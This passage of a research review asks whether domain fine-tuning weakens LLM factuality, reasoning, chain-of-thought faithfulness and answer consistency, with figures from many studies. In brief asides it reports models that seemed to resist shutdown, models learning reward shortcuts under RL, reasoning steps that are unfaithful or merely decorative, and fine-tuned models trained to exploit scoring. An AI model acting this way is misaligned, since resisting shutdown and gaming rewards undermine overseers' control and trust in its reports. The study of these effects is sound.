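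Gains like these may depend heavily on the test. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five methods for making models more factual, including the one from Chen and colleagues but not KnowTuning, on the same general model. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly beat the untrained model on any of four test sets. When they followed the original set-up for Chen's method, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. However, they trained for only a tenth as long as Chen and colleagues did, and they say their results don't show how well the full method works.

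They also found that the usual scores give credit for true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of the biographies from that method. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

### Facts a model can recall but not use

Suppose a hospital's model has learned that sulfamethoxazole inhibits the enzyme CYP2C9 and that CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin. It can answer a question about either fact, but it may still guess when asked how sulfamethoxazole affects warfarin levels.

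One possible reason is that the model learned which words occur together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used negation to tell the two apart. They trained models on statements about invented places, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." If a model has learned the relation, "Copperton" should be far less likely after "The capital city of Andoria is not" than after "The capital city of Andoria is". After training on plain statements, even with ten phrasings of each fact, it was about equally likely after both, as expected if the models had learned only that the words occur together.

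The researchers also wrote a second training text that never linked the country and its capital directly. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each and then say that the capital of Andoria is green, so the model had to work out which city was the capital. Both texts taught Llama 3 8B to answer every simple question. On questions that needed two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the model scored 38.8% after training on the direct text and 92.5% after the indirect one. The 70-billion-weight version did no better with the direct text, scoring only 35.0%.

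The experiment used only 20 invented countries, and real professional text is more varied. A pharmacology textbook mentions CYP2C9 in many contexts, some of which require the reader to connect facts. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that models trained on large, diverse collections of text from one field can often use what they learned. The risk seems greatest for training sets made of short questions and answers that each state one fact directly.

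Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied what happens inside the network with facts of this kind. They trained models on facts that were new to the models, taken from a biomedical and an academic knowledge graph. One training question is which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another is which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question chains the two: which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo? After training, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the single biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the chained questions.

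To find out whether the missing fact was in the network at all, they used a technique they call self-patching. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the chained question and save the numbers for the starting word, here "embryo", at one layer.
2. Run the same question again and stop at a different layer.
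3. Replace that layer's numbers for "embryo" with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and see whether the answer is now right.

The researchers tried every pair of layers and repeated the scan after each pass through the training data. The saved numbers come from the same model reading the same question, so they add no outside information. If the answer becomes right, the model must already have had the information it needed, but at the wrong layer.

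Patching, which moves numbers from one layer of the model to another, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the chained questions from 12.4% to 50.4%. Across six models, scores on the biomedical questions rose from 8–18% to 32–54%. The most effective patches moved numbers from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues infer that the middle layers combine facts, and that a newly learned fact often doesn't reach them in a usable form. Further training may not fix this, because once the model can recall the fact, its training error is close to zero and the weights barely change.

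The patched scores are an upper limit, because the researchers picked the layers that worked best, which required knowing the answers. Some of the improvement also comes from any disturbance to the network, since patching in numbers from an unrelated fact raised the score to 19.4%. Stronger evidence for the explanation comes from a training experiment, in which the researchers added a term to the loss that pulls a middle layer's numbers towards those of a later layer. With no patching afterwards, scores on chained questions nearly doubled for two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for two Llama models.

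It isn't clear how much of this problem remains when a model writes out its reasoning. Once it has written "IGFBP3", it only has to answer the second question, which it can already do. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step raised its score on chained questions to 39.0%, but the smallest Qwen model's score rose only from 7.8% to 13.2%. On questions that ask what two entities have in common, writing out the steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.4% to 39.8%.

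In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied written reasoning directly, using 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They identified which necessary facts each model lacked or had wrong, then supplied those facts either in the prompt or by fine-tuning. A solution counted as a success only if the answer was right and the reasoning contained every necessary fact.

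On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B succeeded 10.3% of the time without help, 77.7% with the facts in the prompt and 10.4% after fine-tuning on them. These scores don't show whether the fine-tuned model failed to learn the facts or learned them and didn't use them. The new facts often contradicted older ones, such as the name of the previous British prime minister, and this contradiction makes the task harder than learning about something unfamiliar. The same difficulty arises in professional work whenever a guideline or statute changes.

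Having the facts in the prompt wasn't always enough either. Llama 3.2 11B barely improved on the general-knowledge questions, from 12.5% to 13.1%. On the programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini included every necessary fact in 77.0% of its solutions, but only 40.6% worked.

A model that omits one fact from a chain also tends to omit several of the facts that depend on it. When the facts were in the prompt, 8% to 15% of all necessary facts, depending on the subject, were the first one missing from their chain. Another 8% to 32% were missing after an earlier omission.

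### Are richer answers more correct?

SciFactCheck can't show how much detail a specialised model would give without a set length, because every prompt asked for 200 words. But the models didn't all keep to that length, and the study reports how many claims each one made. Multiplying that number by the survey-support score gives roughly how many claims per paragraph were supported, and the remainder were unsupported. The counts aren't exact because the score includes a small penalty for paragraphs with few claims.

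| Scientific model | Claims, before → after | Supported, before → after | Unsupported, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1-Base-32B | 24.7 → 29.6 | 16.3 → 18.0 | 8.4 → 11.6 |
| S1-Base-8B | 22.2 → 24.6 | 14.9 → 14.9 | 7.3 → 9.7 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 17.8 → 19.2 | 11.6 → 12.1 | 6.2 → 7.1 |
| SciTulu-7B | 16.4 → 16.9 | 10.3 → 10.7 | 6.1 → 6.2 |
| SciTulu-70B | 17.6 → 17.3 | 11.5 → 11.3 | 6.1 → 6.0 |
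| SciLitLLM-14B | 18.5 → 15.4 | 12.3 → 9.3 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| SciLitLLM-7B | 17.1 → 14.4 | 11.1 → 8.6 | 6.0 → 5.8 |

S1-Base wrote richer paragraphs, but most of the claims it added had no support in the survey. SciLitLLM wrote shorter paragraphs, and nearly all the claims it dropped were supported. No scientific model made both more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than its general base model.

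The scientific models made between 1% and 9% more claims per 100 words in six of the seven pairs. This count doesn't fully measure what a specialist would call richness, because it gives "warfarin slows clotting" the same weight as a claim that names the enzyme warfarin inhibits.

An answer that makes more claims isn't necessarily more correct. Lyu and colleagues showed that training can increase both the number and the share of correct facts, at least for medical questions like those in the training data. The rise in Knowledge Index after medical SFT is evidence only about the share. In SciFactCheck, the models that added the most claims had a lower share of supported claims. Someone choosing a specialised model would need to see both the number and the share of correct facts, and a separate test of whether the model can combine facts.

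## Does fine-tuning weaken the reasoning itself?

The main evidence that fine-tuning weakens reasoning comes from *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, the paper that introduced Knowledge Index and Information Gain. The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, in two ways. SFT used about 40,000 medical questions, each with a long worked chain of reasoning and a short answer. RL used the same questions with only the correct answers. During RL, the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 if another model judged its answer correct and 0 if not.

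The researchers tested the copies on five sets of medical questions, then repeated the experiment in mathematics with a version of Qwen2.5-7B built for maths. The table gives Knowledge Index as a percentage.

| | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Index, medicine | 49.7 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Information Gain, medicine | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Information Gain, mathematics | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
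| Accuracy, mathematics | 40.5% | 51.9% | 61.7% |

SFT raised Knowledge Index by 13.7 points and cut medical Information Gain by 44%. RL raised Knowledge Index by 10.5 points and slightly increased Information Gain. In mathematics, SFT again lowered Information Gain, even though accuracy rose by 11 points. RL probably changed the model less than SFT, because it used a learning rate 60 times lower and only 20,000 attempts in all, compared with SFT's three passes through 40,000 examples.

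RL improved the facts even though its training data contained no explanations to learn from. The researchers think it taught the model to avoid lines of reasoning that rest on false facts. In their example, a patient has hearing loss after chemotherapy, and both a model trained with SFT alone and one trained with SFT and then RL connect the symptoms to the treatment. The SFT model's answer is carboplatin, whose action it attributes to free radicals, while the other model gives the correct answer, cisplatin. Both drugs can damage hearing, but both work by cross-linking DNA, so the SFT model has a fact wrong. The example doesn't show that SFT weakened the model's logic, and it doesn't include the untrained model for comparison.

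Another of their cases is closer to the suspected trade-off. A fine-tuned model chose the drug fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. Every medical fact in its reasoning was correct, but they didn't justify the choice. Here too, the model was compared with another fine-tuned model, so the fault may have been there before the medical training.

### Checking the averages

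Some of the study's summary figures disagree. The average fall in Information Gain after SFT is 38.9% in the abstract but 37.1% in the main text. The main text is probably right, because the falls in medicine and mathematics are 44% and 31%, which average about 37%. The rise in medical Knowledge Index after SFT is 6.2% in the introduction but 13.7 points in the results. The results give 6.2% as the gain in medical accuracy, so the introduction may contain the wrong number.

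The medical accuracies are unclear. SFT reportedly beat RL by 4.6% and the base model by 6.2%, but the printed scores are 49.8% for both SFT and RL and 48.2% for the base model.

A more serious problem is that the two medical averages seem to cover different question sets. The Knowledge Index of 63.4 after SFT is the mean over all five sets, but the Information Gain of 0.22 matches the mean over only MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA. Over all five it would be 2.35, because Information Gain is much higher on MedMCQA (9.29) and MMLU-Pro (1.79). The fall in Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22 therefore appears to leave out those two sets.

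There could be a good reason to leave out MedMCQA. Its questions have four options, so a scorer that gave each letter equal probability would have a perplexity of 4. A fall of 9.29 per step over two steps requires a starting perplexity of at least 19.6. The scorer's perplexity therefore probably depended on the answer's wording or format as well as on which option was right. Even then, the Knowledge Index should have covered the same three sets.

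The study also tried RL after SFT, a common order in practice. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but Information Gain stayed at 2.35 over the five sets and 0.22 over the three. RL had slightly raised Information Gain when applied to the base model, but it didn't restore what was lost during SFT. Knowledge Index rose by only 0.8 points on average. The text gives this gain as 2.2 points, which matches the average without PubMedQA, the only set where the score fell.

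The model answered many more questions correctly, but its scores for facts and reasoning did not improve much, which raises doubts about both measures. The study reports a correlation of 0.998 between average Knowledge Index and accuracy across models, but it compared only a handful.

Training a model to reason well in one field didn't help it in another. The researchers also gave the medical training to a version of Qwen that had already learned long mathematical and programming solutions from DeepSeek-R1. This version's accuracy was 38.1% after SFT, and RL lowered that to 31.5%. The ordinary version's accuracy after SFT was 52.8%. The researchers suggest that the new medical material conflicted with what the model had learned before.

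### Longer chains or weaker logic?

Information Gain is an average per step, so it would fall from 0.39 to 0.22 if the fine-tuned chains were about 1.8 times as long but lowered the scorer's perplexity by the same total amount. In mathematics, chains 1.4 times as long would be enough to explain the drop. Chains about 7% shorter could likewise explain the small gain from RL.

The researchers attribute the fall in Information Gain to redundant steps added by SFT. These steps make the chain harder to read and may hide the ones that matter. But a redundant step can still be logical, so the fall is good evidence that SFT made the reasoning less efficient and much weaker evidence that it made the reasoning less coherent.

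The training set-up may have added to the problem. The researchers limited each SFT example to 1,024 tokens, including the question, the reasoning and the answer. If the software cut off longer examples, the model would have trained on reasoning that stopped before its conclusion. It could then have learned to keep adding considerations without learning to bring them together. This could happen with training text on any subject.

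### Training that improves the logic

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT can improve the logic of individual reasoning steps. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 12,700 logic problems with worked solutions, written in ordinary English for some copies and in logical symbols for others. Each problem gives facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them.

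The researchers' evaluation, FineLogic, applies three tests to each step. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies a single rule. The table gives the percentage of chains in which every step passed.

| Model | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, examples in the prompt only | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
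| Llama, SFT in English | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama, SFT in symbols | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen, examples in the prompt only | 10.1 | 35.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, SFT in English | 27.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, SFT in symbols | 35.3 | 9.1 | 19.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, many more reasoning chains were valid from start to finish, but more also contained unused steps. Unused steps also lower Information Gain, so the medical model may have changed in the same way.

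The answers also became more accurate. SFT in English raised Llama's accuracy from 31.7% to 67.5% on new problems from one of the training collections. It also raised accuracy from 40.5% to 71.3% on Multi-LogiEval, a collection that the training didn't include, so the model had learned more than the style of one set of problems.

The validity percentages still call for some caution. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, answered about 77% of the problems in the first collection correctly, but only 13.1% of its chains were valid throughout. It may often reach the right answer despite a bad step. The evaluation may also favour the tidy, explicit steps that the smaller models learned to write through SFT. Longer chains also have more chances to fail, because a single bad step makes the whole chain invalid.

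Zhou and colleagues found better evidence that the logic improved by looking inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to read a model's internal numbers partway through a problem and predict which of six possible next steps the model could derive. The classifier's accuracy rose from 32.0% before SFT to 51.5% after training in English for Llama, but only from 43.3% to 44.3% for Qwen. So Llama seems to have learned something about which conclusions it can derive, while Qwen's gains came more from how it writes out a solution.

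These problems require no professional knowledge, so they can't show what happens when a model learns facts and reasoning together. But they do show that SFT doesn't have to damage a model's logic, and that it can teach the model to make good inferences when the training examples consist of them.

### Medical models and their general bases

Google's MedGemma models are medically trained versions of its general Gemma models. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) tested both families at two sizes, 4 billion and 27 billion weights. They measured only answer accuracy, but varied how much reasoning the models wrote before answering. In one condition, a model answered directly. In another, it had to write about 1,024 words of reasoning first, and the software prompted it to continue reflecting if it stopped early.

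If medical training weakened a model's reasoning, reasoning at length should improve its accuracy less than it improves the accuracy of the general model it was built from. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changes when it reasons at length instead of answering directly.

| Questions | Gemma 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, a mixed biomedical set | +5.0 | +3.4 | +11.5 | +20.2 |
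| Israeli specialist exams | +14.5 | +5.9 | +2.9 | +12.2 |
| PubMedQA, no source text | +15.9 | +5.7 | +20.9 | +6.7 |
| PubMedQA, with the research abstract | +5.0 | −9.3 | +1.3 | −4.6 |

At 4 billion weights, the medical model benefited less than Gemma on all four sets. On the Israeli exams, its score rose from 37.3% to 43.2%, while Gemma's rose from 35.7% to 50.2%. These exams are probably the fairest test because they are recent, so the models are less likely to have seen the questions in training.

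At 27 billion parameters, the results are mixed. On the Israeli exams, both models scored 48.1% when they answered directly, but with long reasoning MedGemma reached 60.3% and Gemma only 51.0%. Medical training seems to have helped the larger model use its reasoning there. On PubMedQA, Gemma gained more, but it started at 21.2% without the abstract, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers. Some of its gain may come from correcting whatever caused that low score.

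The smaller MedGemma model trained on medical images as well as text, while the larger one specialised in text, so size may not explain the difference in their results. Training on scans and slides could have weakened the smaller model's written reasoning even if training on medical text would not.

The clearest sign that fine-tuning may weaken reasoning came from the smaller models when the prompt included the abstract. MedGemma 4B got 73.1% right when it answered directly, but only 56.2% when it reasoned step by step in a single attempt. With the same change, Gemma 4B improved from 60.3% to 64.7%. The abstract contained the necessary facts, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain MedGemma's drop.

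MedGemma's score recovered to 74.3% when the researchers sampled five reasoning chains and took the most common answer. Its reasoning therefore often went wrong, but not always in the same way. They also raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7, so voting wasn't the only change.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula hypothesize that medical training pushed the 4B model towards confident, standard clinical answers. This could explain why long reasoning helped so little on unfamiliar exam questions. It fits less well with the recovery through voting, which works only if the reasoning chains differ. They also found that 13.2% of MedGemma 4B's initially correct answers on PubMedQA became wrong as it continued to reason with the abstract. The same figure for Gemma 4B would help show whether the medical training was responsible.

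MedGemma also tended to write longer chains. At the larger size, it usually needed fewer reminders than Gemma to reach the same amount of text. This makes it more plausible that medical training lengthened the chains in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, although the training data differed.

Results for other medical models are mixed. *FaithMed* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-weight model before and after SFT. The model's average accuracy on seven medical tests rose from 52.5% to 54.2%, but the whole gain came from a test of clinical calculations, a kind of reasoning on which its accuracy nearly doubled. Its average on the other six tests fell from 56.3% to 53.6%.

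*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) compared 77 models on medical questions chosen for their difficulty. The best open models had around 70 billion weights and combined medical training with training in long reasoning. One successful family was Huatuo, which comes from the same project as the medical training data in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*. Such training can evidently produce a model that does well on hard questions, but these models differ in many ways, and the scores don't show whether each one reasoned better or worse than its base model.

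### Attention in a legal model

Accuracy is a poor measure of what changes inside a model. *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024), presented at the JURIX 2024 conference on law and information systems, examines these changes by comparing the general model Mistral 7B with two legal models built from it. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B after continued pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of mostly American, European and British legal text. SaulLM-7B-Instruct is the Base model after SFT on general instructions and synthetic legal tasks.

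The comparison uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. In seven short legal texts, Ho marked the words that express a legal concept and measured the share of attention that went to them.

After continued pretraining, attention tended to fall across the heads for six of the seven concepts. After SFT, this tendency appeared for only three concepts and was slight. For four concepts, the average change in a layer rarely exceeded one percentage point in either direction. Legal training often increased the early layers' attention to the concepts and reduced that of later layers.

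One text contained the phrase "notice of retrenchment", a formal notice to a worker who is losing a job. In the attention head that Ho examined, legal training changed the attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the pieces of "retrenchment". Ho concludes that the model had not learned to treat the phrase as a single legal concept. One head is weak evidence for this, since the model could represent the phrase elsewhere.

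In Mindstone's *Investigating the Effects of Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning on LLM Reasoning*, a recorded talk about the study, Ho proposes attention as a measure of how much a model uses a domain's concepts. The paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about how well attention explains a model's output. The experiment covers only seven texts and has no ordinary phrases for comparison, so the same shifts might occur for words with no legal meaning. The results suggest that legal training can change a model without giving it a lawyer's concepts. Most importantly, the models didn't write any reasoning, so the study leaves open whether their arguments become less coherent.

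### Does the answer still depend on the chain?

Fine-tuning could also make a model's reasoning less faithful, so that the written steps no longer determine the answer. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested this by comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning. These models are now old, but the before-and-after comparison is still useful.

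The researchers trained separate copies on American medical exam questions, on everyday reading comprehension and on school mathematics. Only the mathematics examples included worked steps. In the other two sets, the examples went straight from the question to the answer. Afterwards the researchers asked the models to reason step by step and altered the chains in three ways:

- **Early termination:** They cut the chain after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked for the answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably didn't need the missing steps.
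- **Filler:** They replaced the later steps with dots. An unchanged answer again suggests that the content of those steps didn't matter.
- **Paraphrase:** They reworded the later steps without changing the meaning. Here an unchanged answer is a good sign, because the answer should depend on the argument and not on its exact wording.

Fine-tuning on the medical or reading questions made Llama less faithful on all three tests. Its answers changed less often when steps were missing and, on average, more often when the steps were only reworded. The effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was small. Lobo and colleagues think this is because larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's answers depended little on its written steps even before fine-tuning, so its faithfulness could not fall as far.

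Some of Llama's chains also became much worse to read. One question described a man who wears contact lenses and has a painful eye and blurred vision. After training on the reading questions, Llama wrote ten almost identical steps saying that his symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention, and then diagnosed herpes zoster keratitis, a viral infection. Cutting a chain like this in half removes almost no information, so the answer is likely to stay the same. The repetition may therefore account for part of the measured fall in faithfulness.

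The original Llama did not do much better. It wrote six varied steps supporting a diagnosis of herpes simplex, partly by describing a photograph that was not in the prompt, but then answered herpes zoster, as the fine-tuned model had. Its steps contained more medical content than the fine-tuned model's, but its answer didn't follow from them.

The fine-tuned Llama contradicted itself more plainly on a maths problem. It calculated that a trader had sold 40 bags of wheat, later changed this to 29, and kept repeating the new number. The original model correctly found 50. After fine-tuning, all three models were also less accurate at maths when they wrote out their reasoning.

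This is evidence that fine-tuning can damage both coherence and faithfulness in a small model. Everyday reading questions had a similar effect, so the results don't show that professional knowledge is the cause. The more likely cause is that the model was trained on thousands of examples that gave answers without any reasoning. The learning rate may also have mattered, since it was 20 times higher for Llama's medical training than for its maths training.

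Lower faithfulness doesn't always mean worse reasoning. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a certain drug combination is dangerous. The answer may then be determined before the model writes any steps, so removing the steps wouldn't change it. The explanation could still be correct and coherent, much as an experienced doctor can recognise a disease at once and then give sound reasons. But a reader couldn't use the steps to check how the model reached its answer.

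More recent evidence on medical models is less discouraging. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) altered the reasoning chains of four specialised models and compared their faithfulness on medical, maths and general-knowledge questions. Med42-8B's average faithfulness score differed from its medical score by only 0.005 in maths and 0.001 on general knowledge, and changing the prompt moved its score by at most 0.025. Meditron-7B scored 0.037 higher in maths than in medicine and 0.060 lower on general knowledge, mostly because its general-knowledge answers were less accurate. So medical training didn't leave these two models faithful only within medicine. But the comparison didn't include the general models they were built from, so both could still have become less faithful everywhere.

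The other two models, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B, wrote compressed chains of reasoning that the method couldn't assess properly. BioMistral scored 0.84 for faithfulness in maths, which the study treats as an artefact of the missing steps. A faithfulness score therefore needs an accompanying check that the model wrote out its reasoning at all.

RL does not reliably protect faithfulness, even though it scored well on Information Gain. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* rewarded only correct answers, and other researchers have found that this can make reasoning chains less trustworthy. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, faithfulness often declined during RL. The paper also tried rewarding models only when the answer was correct and the chain supported it, but the models learned shortcuts that earned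 the reward.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a related problem in small models, mainly on questions that come with a text to consult. Rewarding only the final answer increased the number of unfaithful steps in reasoning chains that reached correct answers. "Unfaithful" has a somewhat different meaning there, mainly that a step does not stay true to the supplied text.

*Drop the Act* (2026) studies reasoning steps that a model writes as if it were still working out an answer it has already settled on. A classifier detects these steps from the model's internal state. When the researchers used it to filter rewards in RL, such steps fell by 11% to 100% across four domains. They treat this problem as separate from whether the stated reasons support the answer, because a step can be logically sound even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

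A few years ago, researchers were pessimistic about training models to reason faithfully. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most faithful chains of thought those models had produced, but the gains were small and didn't carry over to other kinds of questions (*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024).

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had more success with a different reward. A second model reads the first model's chain of thought and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. The first model earns a reward when the prediction is right, which encourages it to write down what its answer depends on. For example, if a hint in the prompt swayed the answer, mentioning the hint in the chain makes the prediction easier.

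This training improved faithfulness more than changing the prompt did. Having a language model rewrite unfaithful chains of thought made the training five times as efficient as RL alone. The improvement held for hints that push a model towards an answer, but not for hints that push it away from one.

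## Does more varied output make the reasoning fluctuate?

Domain fine-tuning might weaken a model's reasoning by making its output more varied. Training on professional text would teach the model more ways to continue a sentence, spreading its probability over more candidates. Sampling would pick among them at random and sometimes pick a bad one, which could affect the next step.

One step in the warfarin example concerns how sulfamethoxazole affects the breakdown of warfarin. A large body of pharmacology text describes many drugs that slow this breakdown and several that speed it up. If a model trained on that text gives "speeds up" a 5% chance where "slows" is correct, about one chain in twenty goes wrong there, and later steps may build on the mistake.

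Small risks like this add up over a chain of reasoning. If each step is sound with probability r, independently of the others, all n steps are sound with probability rⁿ. For ten steps, that is about 82% if each step is 98% reliable and about 60% if each is 95% reliable. Real steps aren't independent, because one mistake tends to lead to others. Mistakes therefore tend to cluster, so more chains would have no errors than the formula predicts for the same average reliability.

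More varied output doesn't necessarily make the reasoning steps less reliable. A model might spread probability across "inhibits", "blocks" and "slows" when all three are correct. Variety can explain fluctuating reasoning only if training moves probability towards bad continuations.

No published study seems to have tested the whole explanation in a professional field, so it remains a hypothesis. The existing evidence covers parts of it and comes mostly from experiments in which a model answers the same question many times.

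### Medical models asked the same question repeatedly

In the closest test, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (*Gaokerena*, 2026) trained Aya-Expanse-8B, a general multilingual model, on 57 million tokens of Persian medical articles and doctors' answers to patients. They then gave the original and medical versions 168 questions from an Iranian medical exam, five times each, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The original chose the same option all five times on 44 questions, and the medical version did so on only 10. The medical version was more accurate, scoring 38.7% against the original's 34.5%. Ghassabi and colleagues conclude that the training added knowledge but made the model less stable.

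The fall in consistency is too large to be chance, but the gain in accuracy was only seven questions and could be chance. The reported entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, rose from 1.21 to 1.62. The second figure is puzzling because, if each question has four options, the medical version's other results imply an average of at most about 1.46 bits. So the count of consistent questions is safer to rely on.

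The researchers suspect that Aya-Expanse is part of the problem. It learned from text written by several models, and further training may bring out the conflicts between them. For each of the 168 questions, MedGemma chose the same option every time. That is surprising because MedGemma samples its reasoning, and its answers in the PubMedQA experiment varied enough for voting to change the result. The software may have run it with little or no randomness here.

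Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, compared four medical models with the general models they came from. They asked each model 1,273 American medical exam questions, ten times each, and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model was consistent.

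| General model → medical model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → MedLlama3 | 72 → 96 | 39 → 89 | 25 → 88 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct → Bio-Medical-Llama-3 | 87 → 88 | 70 → 60 | 55 → 61 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct → BioMistral | 79 → 75 | 58 → 34 | 43 → 35 |
| Llama 1 7B → MedAlpaca | 20 → 49 | 16 → 19 | 18 → 17 |

MedLlama3 became far more consistent than its base model, but that base model had only been pretrained, so much of the gain may come from learning to answer questions at all. The two Instruct models could already answer questions, so they show the effect of medical training more clearly. Their medical versions were about as consistent as before at a temperature of 0.3 and clearly less consistent at 0.7, as the hypothesis predicts. But at 1.0, one was more consistent than its base model and the other was less consistent.

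These models gave the letter of their answer first, and most runs stopped after three tokens, so the differences can't come from mistakes building up along a chain of reasoning. Consistency is also weak evidence of quality. At a temperature of 0.3, BioMistral gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 49% of the questions.

### Contradictions across twenty samples

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, counted contradictions rather than differences of any kind. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each. One asks whether it's fine to drive home after four beers, and another asks which tools the model has access to. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, read all 20 answers to a question together and sorted them into groups, so that answers in the same group were compatible and answers in different groups were not. If group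 k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If ten of them contradict the other ten,

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If 19 of 20 answers agree and one differs, the entropy H is about 0.20. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is about 1.2 in this case and 2 for an even split.

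A coherent model can still give contradictory answers if the question is ambiguous. A doctor asked "Should he stop taking warfarin?" might say yes one day, thinking of next week's operation, and no another day, thinking of the long term. And if two antibiotics would suit a patient equally well, the doctor could recommend a different one each time without being confused.

Graham and colleagues give an example of each from earlier research. Some models seemed to resist being shut down, but mostly stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over their task. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

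Each of the 175 questions is therefore short, has one natural reading, and either involves high stakes or has a clear right answer. Models could also answer in their own words, and one that always replied that the question was unclear would count as consistent. The researchers still had to judge whether each question avoided both problems.

The 16 frontier models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. The fine-tuned models, all built on GPT-4.1, scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position each time, while one fine-tuned version gave five incompatible identities. The sorting of answers into positions seems reliable, because it changed little when the researchers shuffled the answers or used a much smaller model as the judge.

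However, most of these fine-tuned models had learned to misbehave rather than to practise a profession. Their training taught them to write insecure code, exploit the way a task is scored, give personal details that match Hitler's biography, or talk about excrement. Unlike training on a medical textbook, this conflicts with what the original model learned about being helpful, so the model may switch between helping and misbehaving.

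The models closest to ones fine-tuned on a professional domain were trained on technical economics questions whose answers had a left-wing or right-wing slant. They were less consistent than the frontier models but solved school maths problems as well as GPT-4.1 did, so a maths test would have missed the inconsistency. The slant could be the cause rather than the economics, and the experiment has no economics model trained on balanced answers to test this.

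The researchers tried several remedies. Adding longer reasoning to the training examples of three affected models lowered their entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but the models remained less consistent than the frontier models. Mixing the economics examples with an equal number of ordinary ones restored normal consistency. Rewriting the economics answers in the tone of a chatbot made no clear difference on the 175 questions, but it helped in a test with 20 factual questions.

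Mixing in ordinary examples worked even though the training still contained the same economics answers, which suggests that new subject matter alone is not enough to make a model inconsistent. A narrow range of training examples seems a more likely cause. But the ordinary examples may also have weakened the slant, and the researchers ran only a few trials.

The smaller test also separated random variation from the influence of wording. Each factual question had a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant cue, such as the user hoping that shaving makes hair grow back thicker, or hoping that it doesn't. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between repeated answers to the same wording. The insecure-code model and the one trained to exploit scoring contradicted themselves on all 20 questions.

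### One chain or many?

A model that contradicts itself between samples can still write chains that are each coherent, as in the earlier case of the doctor who asks twenty times. A model can also give the same answer every time through incoherent reasoning. As in the original warfarin example, it might say in step 2 that warfarin builds up and in step 4 that it clears faster, then always advise a lower dose. Its entropy could be zero even though every chain is incoherent.

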